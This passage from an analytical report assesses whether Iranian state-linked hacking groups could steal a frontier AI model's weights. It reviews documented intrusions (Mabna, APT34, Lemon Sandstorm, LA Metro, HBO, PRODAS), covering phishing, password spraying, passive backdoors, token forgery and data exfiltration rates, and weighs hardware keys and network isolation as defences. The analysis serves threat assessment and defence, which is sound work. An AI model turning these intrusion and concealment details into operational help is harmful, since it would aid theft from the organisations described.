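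| Target | What Handala or Iranian media asserted | What victims, officials or reporters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Stryker | It wiped over 200,000 systems, took 50 TB of data and forced offices in 79 countries to close | Thousands of wiped devices and disrupted orders; Stryker's March updates do not confirm the 50 TB |
| Kash Patel | It broke into his email in reply to the seizure of its web domains | The FBI said hackers had targeted his personal email, and that the information was old and not governmental |
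| Israeli court and police records | It took 150 GB through a supplier and put the files online | Nothing at first; neither Israel nor the supplier commented |
| US jails | It compromised three technology companies and sent bomb threats to prisons across the country | The threat appeared on inmates' tablets in three jails; Reuters received about 130 GB and authenticated two conversations |

Handala's figures for the Stryker attack look inflated. MedTech Dive reports that Stryker has 56,000 employees and operates in 61 countries, which is fewer countries than Handala claimed to have closed offices in. The claimed theft of 50 terabytes matters more here. That is about fifty times the size of a large model's weights, and moving it at 1 gigabit per second would take more than four and a half days of continuous transfer. If Handala had done this unnoticed, there would be little doubt that Iran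 could move a terabyte. But the only evidence for the figure is Handala's own claim, and the wiping may have destroyed some of the records that would help check it.

The Patel leak succeeded more as publicity than as hacking, and it required no access to an FBI system. IBTimes UK's *Kash Patel Email Leak Explained* describes a sample of more than 300 emails from 2010 to 2019, which Reuters examined but could not verify one by one. A person familiar with the matter told Defense One (2026) that the leaks appeared authentic. Handala also released holiday-style photographs, including one of Patel with a cigar, and Fortune (2026) quotes its boast that he would now join its list of "successfully hacked victims".

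Handala's account of the timing is also doubtful. It said it broke in after the US government seized its domains the week before. But American media had reported in December 2024 that Iranian hackers had targeted Patel and may have read some of his communications. Handala could have kept old material until it had a reason to use it. If so, somebody on the Iranian side can hold stolen data for more than a year without releasing it, which a thief of weights would also have to do.

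Handala's theft of jail data is the best supported of its recent thefts. Reuters received 130 gigabytes, more than six times the upper estimate for the mail traffic in Albania, and Handala said it had more. Some of the files dated from mid-November, so the access was recent. The files included nearly 1,300 recordings of what seem to be inmates' personal calls. Jail officials in two states said that a supplier, Prodigy Solutions, had told them of a security incident, but its chief executive would neither confirm nor deny a breach. Handala also named Tech Friends, whose founder said that his company only licenses software to Prodigy and was not a target.

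The hackers sent bomb threats to the inmates' tablets and wrote to Reuters, though they could have kept quiet and gone on listening to the calls. The group said it wanted to show that American security was "pure illusion".

### Why would Iran choose to be seen?

The timing of the attacks fits retaliation best. The Aramco attack came about four months after a wiper hit Iran's oil ministry, and two years after the discovery of Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel reportedly built to wreck Iranian centrifuges. The Sands attack came four months after Adelson's remark. Handala presented the Stryker attack as retaliation for a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed at least 175 people, according to HNGN's *Stryker Cyberattack Update* (2026). Attackers can invent a motive afterwards, and in a long conflict almost any attack will come soon after some grievance.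 But the choice of victims also supports retaliation, at least for Sands and Albania, since a casino company and a small Balkan state would otherwise be odd priorities for Tehran.

Iran is also much weaker than the United States in conventional weapons, so it has an interest in less expensive ways to harm its opponents. To deter them, it has to let them know who attacked. This seems to conflict with CSIS's explanation that hacktivist personas give Iran deniability and keep its attacks below the threshold of open war. I think both can be true, because a persona lets the victim infer that Iran was responsible while leaving the government's role hard to prove for a while. It is unclear whether the attacks actually deter anyone. Albania responded by cutting diplomatic relations, and the United States responded to the Stryker attack by seizing websites.

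Some of these operations are aimed at Iran's exiles and critics. The U.S. Justice Department said that the MOIS used the seized websites to publish leaks and to call for the killing of journalists, dissidents and Israelis. Secrecy would defeat the purpose of these operations, because an exile who doesn't know that the ministry has read her messages has no reason to stop writing them.

Part of the answer is that these operations take few resources, though this explains the leaks better than the large attacks. An activist group is easy to invent, and its website is easy to replace. CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026) reports that Handala's site was back online a day after the seizure. Leaking an old personal mailbox can bring days of worldwide coverage. But the sponsors of the Albanian operation gave up a year of valuable access to a government's email,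 so they must have expected something in return.

The evidence that these operations are meant to win prestige at home is weaker. Fars, quoting Handala, presented the Israeli records as a "severe blow" to Israel's security, so Iranian state media evidently consider such claims worth reporting. During the 2026 blackout, most Iranians couldn't read Handala's posts online, although they could still hear about them on state television. Hacking units may also want to impress the superiors who decide on their budgets and contracts, which is plausible for an organisation that relies on contractors, but there is little direct evidence for it.

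Finally, outsiders are more likely to learn of destructive operations than quiet ones, which skews the public record. Suppose that Iranian teams ran ten quiet operations for every destructive one, and that outsiders learned of every destructive operation but only a tenth of the quiet ones. Half of the publicly known operations would then be destructive, when the true share was one in eleven. Nobody knows the real proportions, but quiet operations can take much longer to become public. The Stryker attack was known within hours, whereas the US government did not publicly describe the MOIS-linked thefts that began in late 2023 until August 2026. Those thefts included break-ins at several local, state and federal government offices in the summer of 2024, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions Iran-Linked Hackers Behind Critical Infrastructure Breaches* (2026).

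Selection and retaliation explain different things, so both can apply. Iran's programme as a whole looks so destructive and public from outside because covert operations are less likely to be noticed. This selection effect can't explain why the hackers who had access to Albania's government email gave up that access, which requires a political purpose such as retaliation.

### Skill and aims

The destructive attacks show skill mainly in the early steps of a theft. Iranian teams have repeatedly broken into large organisations, collected passwords and gained administrator access. In Albania they stayed for over a year. But these were not hard targets compared with a frontier AI developer. One way in was a two-year-old flaw on a public server, which ordinary maintenance would have fixed.

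The tools are less impressive than the damage they did. Kaspersky researchers who analyzed the original Shamoon found basic coding errors and thought its programmers were skilled amateurs. The encryptor used in Albania had a similar flaw. It was supposed to launch a script to delete Windows' own backup copies and shut down backup software, but the script never ran because the programmer had left out a backslash, according to the FBI and CISA. The wiper used in Albania relied on a legitimate disk driver from the same commercial product that Shamoon had used ten years earlier. Reusing a tool that works is sensible, and governments rarely use their best code in a wiper that security companies will soon study. Still, nothing in these attacks suggests the kind of original technical work needed to get past protection built into hardware.

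An intruder with an administrator's password can use it to erase the machines or to keep reading them. A decision to destroy or publish is therefore evidence of what the sponsors wanted, but little evidence of whether the team could have stayed hidden. If a patient team got inside an AI company during a war, its sponsors might order it to destroy the company's systems before it had found the weights.

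Hackers may also steal data before a destructive or public attack. Those who wiped systems at Los Angeles's transit authority in March 2026 also took at least 700 gigabytes, according to findings by the security company Gambit reported in i24NEWS's *Iranian hackers linked to Tehran spy agency behind LA transit breach*. Wiping can help hide a theft, because it may destroy the logs that would show which files left the network. A victim busy restoring thousands of wiped computers might also take weeks to ask whether a model had been stolen.

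Iranian officials who sponsor hacking might not want to keep a stolen model secret. Publishing the weights of a leading American model would humiliate its developer and the US government far more than publishing a few hundred old emails. The attackers would have to stay hidden only until they had copied the weights, and they would not need the hardware to run the model. But publication would also give the model to everyone else, including Israel, so it makes sense only for a government that values the embarrassment more than the model. Handala's record suggests that some people in Tehran might have that preference.

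## How do Iran's spies get into networks, and how long do they stay hidden?

Iranian spies usually get into networks by ordinary means. They trick people into giving up their passwords, guess weak passwords, or exploit software flaws for which the victim hasn't installed the available fix. They are often more careful once inside, and in several documented cases they stayed for many months. These cases are the main evidence that Iran can work covertly.

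### Winning someone's trust

APT42, one of the IRGC's teams, starts by getting to know its targets. In one campaign, according to Fokker and Fernández Provecho, its operators sent personalised WhatsApp messages to senior government and defence officials, then led them to a site that installed a *backdoor*, a hidden program that lets an intruder return. The backdoor ran almost entirely in memory, so it left little on the disk for investigators to find. It could record keystrokes, capture the screen and steal session cookies, which keep a browser logged in. Someone who copies a session cookie can often use the account without the password.

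APT35 relies more on fake login pages. Between January and June 2025, it targeted Israeli academics, technology professionals and journalists with pages on more than 130 web domains. As victims typed, the pages captured their passwords and the one-time codes that many services also require, so the operators could use the codes before they expired. Staff at an AI company would not be an unusual target for this group.

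### Guessing passwords

APT33 tried common passwords at thousands of organisations between February and July 2023, according to Microsoft (2023). Microsoft sees many such attempts because it runs the login systems. Trying one password on many accounts avoids the lockout triggered by repeated failures on one account. Microsoft did not say how many accounts the group got into, but saw the group take data in only "a small number of intrusions".

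Password spraying produces many failed logins, which defenders can notice. The hackers sent their attempts through Tor, a network that conceals a user's internet address, but in late May and June they worked almost exclusively between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Iranian time, which pointed to Iran. Those hours fall at night in San Francisco, when an employee's account would normally be idle. Activity then would look unusual, but fewer of the company's analysts would be awake to see it.

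Once inside, some of the same hackers were much quieter. They created new cloud subscriptions within a victim's account and used them to communicate with the attackers' servers. In March 2023 they stole the secret keys that one victim's login server used to sign proof of employees' identities. An intruder with those keys can forge this proof for any user and skip the login check. Microsoft judged many of these cloud methods materially more sophisticated than anything the group had done before. A noisy break-in therefore doesn't reliably predict how stealthy a team will be later.

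The group kept using password spraying in later campaigns. Practical 365's *Peach Sandstorm* (Microsoft's name for APT33) explains that the group also attacked educational institutions to obtain infrastructure, but its real targets were satellite, oil and gas, and government organizations in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Traffic from a university's account looks less suspicious than traffic from an unknown server.

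### Known flaws and other people's access

Other teams attack equipment that has to accept connections from the internet. A company's VPN gateway, for example, lets staff reach the internal network from home, so an intruder who takes it over may reach the network too. The Hacker News (2025), citing research by the security company Dragos, reports that a group called Lemon Sandstorm has exploited known flaws in VPN products from Fortinet, Pulse Secure and Palo Alto Networks. Such attacks depend on the victim being slow to install updates, as large organisations often are.

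An intruder can also come in through a company that the victim already trusts. UNC1549, which spies on aerospace and defence firms, is best known for fake job offers, but Google's security company Mandiant found that it also exploits "trusted connections with third-party suppliers and partners" (quoted by OPTIC Lab). In July 2026 Check Point described another team, Cavern Manticore, that reached its targets through IT providers and the software they use to manage clients' computers remotely. SentinelOne's *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape* rates that team's link to the MOIS as only moderately certain, because a single company has reported it.

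### Which of these would work against an AI company?

Suppose an AI company keeps its weights on isolated machines that few employees can reach, and requires *hardware login keys*, small devices that employees plug in or tap when they log in. The device's response works only for the web address that requested it, so attackers can't use a response collected by a fake page at another address. A guessed password is also useless without the device. The table compares how well these two defences work against the methods above.

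| Way in | Would hardware keys stop it? | Could it lead to isolated weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake login page | Yes, if the company accepts no weaker login | Not without another way in |
| Password spraying | Yes, on the same condition | Not without another way in |
| Malware on an employee's computer | No, because the intruder can act after the employee has logged in | Only if that employee can read the weights |
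| Known flaw in an internet-facing device | No, because the flaw can bypass the login | Only if the device connects to the isolated machines |
| A supplier's access | Often not, since the supplier may log in by other means | Only if the supplier manages those machines |
| Forged proof of identity | No | Only if the same login server controls access to the weights |

Hardware keys would thus block the two methods Iranian teams have practised most, but not APT42's backdoor or UNC1549's job offers, which put malware on a person's own computer. AI researchers get many job offers, so a fake one would not seem strange. The forged login also shows why a company has to guard its login server as carefully as the weights. Microsoft advises customers to protect such servers as they do their most critical systems.

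But all six methods mainly help an attacker get into a network. An attacker who wants isolated weights still has to cross the boundary that isolates them, and there are few documented cases of Iranian teams crossing such boundaries.

### The longest known intrusions

The table lists four of the strongest cases of Iranian patience, apart from the 14 months that intruders spent in Albania's government network. None of the accounts includes the amount of data taken.

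| Team | Victim | Known duration | What it took | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT34 | An unnamed Middle Eastern government | February to September 2023 | Files, emails and passwords | Symantec detected malicious activity on at least 12 computers |
| Lemon Sandstorm | A Middle Eastern operator of critical infrastructure | May 2023 to December 2024, perhaps from May 2021 | Selected emails | Fortinet investigated; first clue not given |
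| UNC1860 | Governments and telecoms firms in the Middle East | No figure for any single victim | Lasting access, which it passed to other teams | Mandiant studied its tools |
| UNC1549 | Western aerospace, defence and telecoms firms | A campaign from June 2022 into 2026 | Passwords and browser data, judging by its tools | Several security companies tracked the campaign |

APT34 used a backdoor that watched the emails arriving at the government's own mail server. Some of those emails contained commands, which the backdoor carried out before secretly forwarding the results, according to The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked OilRig* (2023). This would look like ordinary mail to an administrator. The intrusion lasted eight months, which Symantec analyst Dick O'Brien told The Record was "near the upper end of the scale".

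The case has two weaknesses as evidence about APT34 in the Gulf. Symantec did not name the country, and its label for the hackers, Crambus, covers both APT34 and MuddyWater, as SecurityWeek points out. Fokker and Fernández Provecho describe a later APT34 campaign against governments in the Emirates and elsewhere in the Gulf, in which the group stole passwords from hijacked mail servers, but they do not say how long it went undetected. They also found that APT34 spent November 2024 to April 2025 setting up servers and web domains that posed as an Iraqi academic institution and fictitious British technology firms, before researchers had seen it use any malware from them. The group reused access keys across several servers, which makes the servers easier to link.

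The Lemon Sandstorm intrusion lasted about 18 months. The intruders entered on 15 May 2023 with stolen VPN logins, and the victim began to push them out around 23 November 2024. Fortinet also found signs that they may have had access from May 2021, which would make it three and a half years. Press reports say nearly two years, but that includes the intruders' failed attempts to return.

The intruders planted several backdoors in case the victim found one, and added more when the clean-up began. After the victim removed the backdoors in December 2024, the intruders sent phishing messages to 11 employees and tried to exploit flaws in software that records staff attendance. Fokker and Fernández Provecho call these flaws zero-days, meaning that the maker doesn't yet know about them. The Hacker News lists them as known flaws with public identifiers from 2023, so "zero-day" is probably wrong and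 would overstate the intruders' skill.

This case is the closest published parallel to a theft of isolated weights. Fortinet thought a key target was the restricted network that controls the victim's physical equipment. To get past internal barriers, the intruders chained up to four tools that relay traffic between machines. They reached systems next to the restricted network, but Fortinet found no evidence that they got into it, despite a year and a half inside the victim's network. They may have failed or been waiting for orders.

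Lemon Sandstorm does not always try to stay hidden. In 2024 US agencies accused it of deploying ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Fokker and Fernández Provecho link the group to a ransomware operation that made over $4 million in four months in 2025.

**UNC1860.** Most backdoors regularly contact a server outside the network, and defenders look for that traffic. A *passive* backdoor waits for a signal from outside, so defenders have almost nothing to notice until someone uses it. *UNC1860 and the Temple of Oats* (Shulman, Mimran and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of such tools and attributes them to UNC1860, a team probably linked to the MOIS. Dark Reading's *Meet UNC1860* reports that the team has more than 30 custom tools. The team gets in through vulnerable internet-facing servers, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Iranian APT UNC1860 targets Middle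 Eastern networks*.

UNC1860 appears to specialise in getting into networks for other groups. Dark Reading says it has handed over access to APT34 and to Scarred Manticore, another spying group. It has also reportedly supplied access for destructive attacks (The Record, *Iran backdoors planted across Middle East telecoms, government agencies, Google says*). Specialisation would help with a theft of model weights, because the team that gets in would not need to know how to find or handle a model. But each handover adds people who know about the access, and the next team might use it to wipe the network.

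**UNC1549** is the group whose victims most resemble an AI company, since they include Western firms with valuable technical secrets. Fokker and Fernández Provecho say it compromised dozens of devices at many organisations, hid its communications among ordinary cloud traffic and developed separate tools for stealing passwords, copying browser data and keeping access. It was still active during the war, when researchers found six new variants of its malware in use between February and April 2026, according to SentinelOne. FortiGuard Labs' *UNC1549 Critical Infrastructure Espionage Attack* calls it only a "suspected" Iran-linked group. Although its campaign lasted several years, the hackers may not have spent years inside any one company.

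If an Iranian team could stay in an AI company's network for as long as these teams stayed in their victims' networks, time would not be the main obstacle. Moving one terabyte at only 100 kilobytes per second takes 116 days, and APT34 stayed in a victim's network for about twice that long. But the known victims were mostly regional governments and utilities, which probably watched their networks less closely than a leading AI company would.

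Hackers can also find new uses for access they already have. In early February 2026, before the air strikes began, MuddyWater was inside the networks of a US bank, a US airport and the Israeli operation of an American software supplier. Researchers found several backdoors and an attempt to send data to commercial cloud storage. SentinelOne argues that such access is Iran's most valuable cyber asset because hackers can use it to spy now and for something else later. It also cautions that early access doesn't prove that the hackers were preparing for war. If Iran broke into an AI supplier for some other reason, it could later use that access to try to reach the model's weights.

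### Inside an APT35 office

In October 2025 someone published internal APT35 documents on the code-sharing site GitHub. They include performance reports, lists of targets, technical notes, stolen passwords and a log of when staff entered and left a building, according to DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). DomainTools, which sells information about web domains and online threats, attributes the files to a unit of the IRGC's intelligence organisation.

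The work looks like an office job. One team turned published software flaws into working attacks, and another collected passwords and maintained access. A phishing team wrote lures and tested web pages. A fourth team watched hijacked mailboxes, marked the valuable ones and passed what it found to intelligence analysts. Operators reported their hours, completed tasks and success rates each month, and supervisors wrote comments such as "approved" or told them to retrain. The times in the building log match bursts of phishing and network break-ins.

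A campaign that began in May 2022 shows how the teams worked together:

1. They drew up lists of mail servers at ministries, customs authorities and companies in countries such as Turkey, Lebanon, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and South Korea.
2. They broke in through flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail software. The best known of these, ProxyShell, had had a fix since 2021.
3. They copied each organisation's internal address book.
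4. They sent phishing messages to the people in it.
5. They kept reading the mailboxes they had captured.

The unit's daily tables recorded lures sent, passwords captured and how long operators kept access to each mailbox. So at least one Iranian unit judged its staff partly on how well they stayed hidden. But a manager who needs good figures every month has reason to prefer many easy mailboxes to one very hard target. An attempt to steal weights might produce nothing to report for a year, so it would probably need a separate team or an exemption from the quotas.

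DomainTools concludes that these were salaried staff, not a loose group of contractors. This is evidence against the view that Iran's programme depends on hackers for hire, though perhaps not strong evidence, because Abbas Rahrovi, whom DomainTools names as the unit's head, allegedly ran a network of front companies. DomainTools' account is also its own reading of the Persian files, and the people who wrote the reports may have overstated their own work. DomainTools treats APT35 and APT42 as one cluster, while Fokker and Fernández Provecho profile them separately.

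Later files from the leak cover the unit's purchases. DomainTools' *The APT35 Dump Episode 4* describes dozens of throwaway identities, each used to rent a cheap server with cryptocurrency, so that the renters looked like hobbyists with side projects. The files also tie APT35 to Moses Staff, one of Iran's showier front personas, so the same bureaucracy supported both patient spying and public attacks.

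The leak suggests Iran could have trouble keeping a stolen model secret, because a unit whose work was secret couldn't keep its own staff records, methods and receipts off the internet.

### How do outsiders rate Iran's skill?

The U.S. Intelligence Community's annual threat assessment (2026), the most authoritative recent rating of Iran's cyber capabilities, says that Iran has used cyber attacks effectively against "poorly defended targets and weaker opponents", such as Albania. It adds that Iran struggled to defend itself or hit back during its 12-day war with Israel in June 2025. By contrast, it calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to U.S. networks, describes Russia's threat as advanced, and calls North Korea's programme "sophisticated and agile".

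North Korea gets its own people hired by foreign companies under false identities, and the assessment warns that such insiders threaten even targets with stronger defences. It describes no similar Iranian programme. UNC1549 instead poses as the employer, which can get malware onto an employee's computer but doesn't place an agent inside the company.

The assessment is brief, though, and its remark about weak opponents is more about attacks than spying. It uses information up to 14 March 2026, three days after the Stryker attack, and repeats Handala's claims about that attack without confirming them. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) criticizes the assessment for understating cyber risks in general.

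Independent ratings are scarcer and older. In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute in London, placed Iran in the lowest of its three tiers of national cyber power. But it was rating whole countries, including their defences, digital economies and diplomacy, so a country in the lowest tier can still be very good at one kind of theft. It put North Korea in the same tier, and US intelligence says North Korean hackers bring in at least $1 billion a year from cryptocurrency theft and other financial crime.

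Companies that investigate intrusions tend to rate Iran's hackers more highly. Fokker and Fernández Provecho rank Iran among the world's most active and adaptive state hackers. Microsoft's 2025 review, quoted in The National (2026), describes "long-term espionage against critical infrastructure" by Iran's intelligence services, mainly against regional adversaries. Security companies benefit when an opponent seems frightening, but they also see the quiet intrusions at first hand. Both views can be right, because a state can be persistent and effective against its neighbours without being able to beat the best defences.

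### How much does the public record miss?

All these judgements rest largely on detected operations. RAND concludes that judging only by such operations leads people to systematically underestimate the most advanced methods, because many of its experts said that top-level state attacks mostly stay secret. Iran could have a much better team than any that outsiders have described.

RAND's point applies only partly to Iran. It concerns OC5 operations, the top of the scale, which even the most advanced states run infrequently, and no public evidence shows that Iran runs any. Iran's ordinary spying must be undercounted too, but undiscovered operations of the usual kind would mean that Iran is more active than it looks, not more skilful.

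US and Israeli intelligence also watch Iran unusually closely. They have penetrated its networks and tracked down the people who run its hacking units. The unflattering rating came from the US government, which employs the American experts who know about secret operations and could draw on classified material. The public version may leave out the most worrying part, but it is hard to see why the government would make Iran sound weaker than it believes Iran to be.

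The lack of public evidence for an elite Iranian team is a stronger reason to doubt that one exists if such a team would probably have been noticed by now. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone starts with a 30% belief that Iran has a secret team as good as the best American ones, and thinks such a team would have a 40% chance of escaping all public notice until now. Since nobody has publicly identified one, the chance that it exists falls to 0.3 × 0.4 ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7), or about 15%. If the team would have had a 90% chance of escaping notice, the result is 28%, barely below the starting 30%. Of the two chances of escaping notice, 40% seems closer to the truth than 90%. Even Stuxnet, which its makers wanted to keep secret, came to light, and researchers have been studying Iranian hackers for well over a decade.

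Reported dwell times are also biased. An intrusion enters the record only when it ends or someone finds it, so one that began in 2024 and will last five years is still missing. This makes Iranian teams look less patient than they are. But companies write up remarkable cases and rarely report an intruder they removed after two days, which makes the typical stay look longer than it is. The eight months and eighteen months above are therefore near the top of what outsiders have found, and are weak evidence of how long a typical Iranian intrusion lasts.

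SentinelOne treats public reports of attacks on Iran's own networks as a minimum, and warns against filling the gaps with rumour. The same caution applies to Iran's hidden successes. It is reasonable to assume that Iranian teams have stayed longer and in more places than the record shows. But most of the intrusions that nobody has noticed are probably in poorly monitored networks, where they are easier to miss. Even a large number of them would only slightly raise the odds of success against a company that watches its weights closely.

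## What large or closely guarded data has reached Iran by theft?

Iranian hackers have stolen more data than a frontier model's files contain, and they have stolen closely guarded material, but most known cases involved only one or the other. Stealing model weights would require both, because the thief would have to take about a terabyte from one of the best-protected places in a company.

Most of the evidence comes from US indictments. Prosecutors can obtain logs and emails that companies rarely publish, so their accounts include dates and volumes that other reports lack. But an indictment is an accusation, and most of these accounts have not been tested in court because most of the men charged are in Iran, out of reach of American courts.

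### How the Mabna Institute took 31.5 terabytes

The best-documented large theft is the Mabna Institute's campaign against universities. The hackers looked up what professors worked on and had published, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*, which announced the first charges in 2018. They then emailed each professor, posing as an academic at another university who had read one of the professor's recent articles and wanted to see several others. Links in the email led to a copy of the professor's university login page, at a web address that looked almost right. Professors who thought the system had logged them out typed in their passwords, which the hackers recorded.

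The hackers targeted more than 100,000 accounts and got into about 8,000. They used those accounts to download journals, theses, dissertations and e-books, and sent at least 31.5 terabytes to servers they controlled outside the United States. The campaign ran from about 2013 until at least December 2017.

The 14-count indictment of August 2026 charges 17 people instead of nine, but the announcement, which Iran Watch republished, again lists 144 American universities and 31.5 terabytes of data. The number of foreign universities rises only from 176 to 178. Eight more years of investigation apparently turned up more people and more company victims, but not much more university data.

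Both announcements also say that American universities spent about $3.4 billion to obtain and access the data. This is what the universities paid, not what they lost, since they could still use the material after the theft. If a typical article takes up 2 megabytes, 31.5 terabytes would hold almost 16 million articles, but many of them could be duplicates because hundreds of libraries subscribe to the same journals.

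### How fast did the data leave?

The totals allow some rough averages, if one assumes that the campaign ran at a steady pace for five full years.

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Data per compromised account | 3.9 GB |
| Data per university | 98 GB |
| Data per day, all universities together | 17 GB |
| Data per day from one university | 54 MB |
| Time for the whole campaign to collect 1 TB | 58 days |

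Seventeen gigabytes a day is only about 200 kilobytes per second. Iranian contractors seem to have sustained that rate for years, and it would be enough to steal a large model in two months. This is evidence that they are persistent and can receive and store data on this scale.

But the flow was spread across 322 universities, which lost an average of 54 megabytes a day each. That is about 27 articles at 2 megabytes each, which a single department could easily read in a day. At that rate, taking 1 terabyte from one university would have taken 51 years. Some universities must have lost much more than the average, but the announcements don't break down the total by university.

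### Why was a library easier to rob than a model would be?

The professors' accounts already had permission to read what the hackers took, so the hackers didn't need special rights or have to get past an internal barrier after logging in. Downloading articles is a normal use of a library, so each download looked like a professor doing research.

If one professor ignored the email, another at the same university could open the same library, so a campaign that failed 92% of the time still produced thousands of usable accounts. But only a few companies have frontier models, and within each of them only a few accounts can read the weights, so sending more emails does not help much if none of the people with those accounts falls for one.

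Articles are also useful one at a time, whereas a thief with half of a model's files probably has nothing that works. Stopping a theft of weights even at 90% may therefore save the model, while stopping the Mabna hackers after a year would have saved only the articles they had not yet taken.

The campaign was nonetheless fairly covert. Before the 2018 announcement, the FBI gave foreign police forces details of victims in their countries so that the victims could be told, which suggests that some universities didn't know they had been hacked. Most universities probably weren't looking for this kind of theft, so their ignorance is only modest evidence of the hackers' skill.

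Mabna's two resale websites, whose customers included Iranian public universities, were a bigger threat to its secrecy. A customer who downloaded too much through a professor's account could have drawn attention to the account. Reselling was a sensible way to make money from articles that hundreds of libraries already held, but it would not suit a stolen model the state wanted to keep to itself.

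The hackers sent the 31.5 terabytes to servers in other countries, and buyers in Iran received some of it. The announcements don't specify how much reached Iran.

### Mailboxes, HBO and the later break-ins

Mabna's hackers used password spraying against companies and government bodies. Once in, they copied whole mailboxes. In many cases they also set up a rule that forwarded the victim's new messages to their own address. Forwarding is harder to notice because the hackers no longer have to log in, but an administrator who lists the forwarding rules will find it.

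In 2018 prosecutors counted 36 American companies among the victims, 11 of them technology companies. By 2026 the count of American companies had risen to at least 42. An AI researcher's email might show where the weights are and who can read them, so stealing it would help with the early steps of a theft. It wouldn't provide the weights themselves, because people don't send them by email.

The 2017 theft from the television company HBO is more like stealing model weights, because HBO kept its unreleased programmes private. In a separate case, prosecutors charged Behzad Mesri with stealing HBO's data and demanding about $6 million in Bitcoin. The 2026 indictment alleges that five other men took a direct part, but its announcement doesn't include the amount of data stolen. The hackers claimed at the time to have 1.5 terabytes, and they had at least some of it, because they leaked scripts and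 unaired episodes.

If Iranian hackers took 1.5 terabytes from HBO, as they claimed, they stole more data than a trillion-parameter model occupies at 8 bits per parameter. HBO also resembles an AI developer in that both routinely move very large files. But hackers who want a ransom have a reason to exaggerate how much they took. They also have to tell the victim about the theft, so we can't tell from this case whether they could have kept it secret. The announcement presents the hack as part of the Mabna Institute's activities but doesn't name a government client, and the ransom demand suggests that the men did it for money.

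Three of the 2026 defendants allegedly went on to break into more companies and at least two government bodies, costing the victims over $20 million in investigation and repairs. These are probably some or all of the intrusions that the Treasury attributes to hackers working for the MOIS. The Treasury sanctioned another defendant, Arman Kahzadian, for allegedly receiving or using business information stolen by hackers, according to Starks (2026), in *Treasury sanctions alleged Iranian hackers as part of ‘economic D-Day’*. The victims included defence contractors and information technology firms, so these thefts could be more relevant to AI companies than the university campaign. Neither the Justice Department nor the Treasury has said how much data the hackers took or how well the victims had guarded it.

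### Los Angeles: 700 gigabytes, left in the open

The strongest evidence that an Iranian team can quickly take a lot of data from one place comes from an intrusion that staff at the Los Angeles County Metropolitan Transportation Authority detected around 16 March 2026. About two weeks later, a group calling itself Ababil of Minab claimed to have wiped an enormous amount of the authority's data and published a video of itself inside the network. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that the Israeli company Gambit Security found the hackers had also taken at least 700 gigabytes of emails, backups and other files.

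The hackers seem to have taken the data quickly. The intrusion ran for several days before the authority noticed it and cut off parts of its network, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers reached LA Metro’s rail-yard control display in March*. The security company Hunt.io found copies of the authority's databases dated 9 to 15 March (*Ababil of Minab Exposed*, 2026). If the hackers took the 700 gigabytes over those seven days, they averaged 100 gigabytes a day, or about 1.2 megabytes per second, and would have needed ten days to take a terabyte.

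This estimate could be too high or too low. The dates are those of the database copies, not the transfer, and nobody has published a traffic log. The hackers may have been taking other files for weeks, or they may have sent most of the data in a single night.

Gambit found the data because the thieves had left it exposed online. Hunt.io found a server in the Netherlands whose files anyone could open. Hunt.io's scanners first detected the open directory on 28 April, and it was still active on 26 May. The operators had left a record of their typed commands there, along with the victims' files. They had also written a program to receive large files in encrypted pieces and resume interrupted uploads. Ordinary file-transfer software can do much the same, so this doesn't show unusual skill, but somebody on the team had clearly thought about how to move large files. The program also redirected requests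 for non-existent pages to the FBI's website, apparently as a disguise.

Hunt.io captured only about 5 gigabytes from the server, a little over 1 gigabyte of it from Los Angeles, and could not retrieve some of the larger files. Its findings support the claim that the theft occurred but not the 700-gigabyte figure, which comes only from Gambit. If the same operators had stored a stolen model in that directory for four weeks, anyone who found it, including Iran's adversaries, could have downloaded the weights.

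Gambit also links the hackers to the Iranian state, saying they worked for the MOIS, according to The Record's *Iranian intelligence service behind hack of LA transit system, researchers say*. Part of the evidence is that the open server had received files from another server, which hosted a fake support site for traumatised Israeli soldiers in 2025. Hunt.io's own records also connect that other server to the fake site, but the company says it has not independently verified the attribution to the MOIS. The Next Web says the evidence ties the equipment, rather than any particular operator, to Iran. The transit authority has not confirmed any of this, saying that attribution was part of the investigation and that it would not speculate. Ababil claims to be an independent activist group.

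Gambit's founders include veterans of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, who know Iranian hackers well but may also be inclined to blame them. I think the attribution to Iran is probably right, because two companies found the same connection between the servers. The attribution to the MOIS in particular is less certain.

The authority said it had found no indication of harm to customer or employee data, but Hunt.io found employees' personnel documents on the server, including one worker's divorce filing. The authority may have made its statement before it knew what had been taken. Even so, the discrepancy shows that a victim's first account of a theft can be badly incomplete. An AI company that announced after a break-in that its weights were safe could be wrong in the same way.

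The hackers erased databases, virtual machines and storage, partly with scripts and partly by hand, and damaged the backups. Gambit found other victims, among them an Israeli university and a Turkish insurance broker, whose data the hackers had taken without destroying anything. The operators or their sponsors evidently decided for each victim whether to wipe its systems.

### PRODAS: munitions software behind a lock

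In a smaller theft, Iranian hackers took a program that its owner had tried to protect from copying. Arrow Tech, an engineering company in Vermont, sold the program, PRODAS, for designing projectiles, from bullets to GPS-guided artillery shells. The US government classed it as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. A copy usually cost between $40,000 and $800,000. Customers downloaded a locked version and received a *dongle*, a small hardware key with a code that unlocked the program.

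The indictment in *United States of America v. Mohammed Saeed Ajily and Mohammed Reza Rezakhah* (U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont, 2016) alleges that the theft was a commercial job. Ajily, an Iranian businessman, told the hacker Rezakhah which programs to get. A third man, Nima Golestaneh, obtained servers in Canada and the Netherlands that made the attacks harder to trace. On 22 October 2012, Rezakhah allegedly broke into an Arrow Tech computer and sent a version of PRODAS that was about four months old to the Dutch server. In April 2013, Ajily was offering PRODAS for sale.

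Ajily advertised his hackers' services for Iranian government bodies and military industries, and several of them gave him certificates of appreciation. The indictment doesn't allege that the government ordered this theft, but a state that rewards people for bringing it foreign software doesn't have to order each theft. A businessman might one day see the same opportunity in a stolen AI model.

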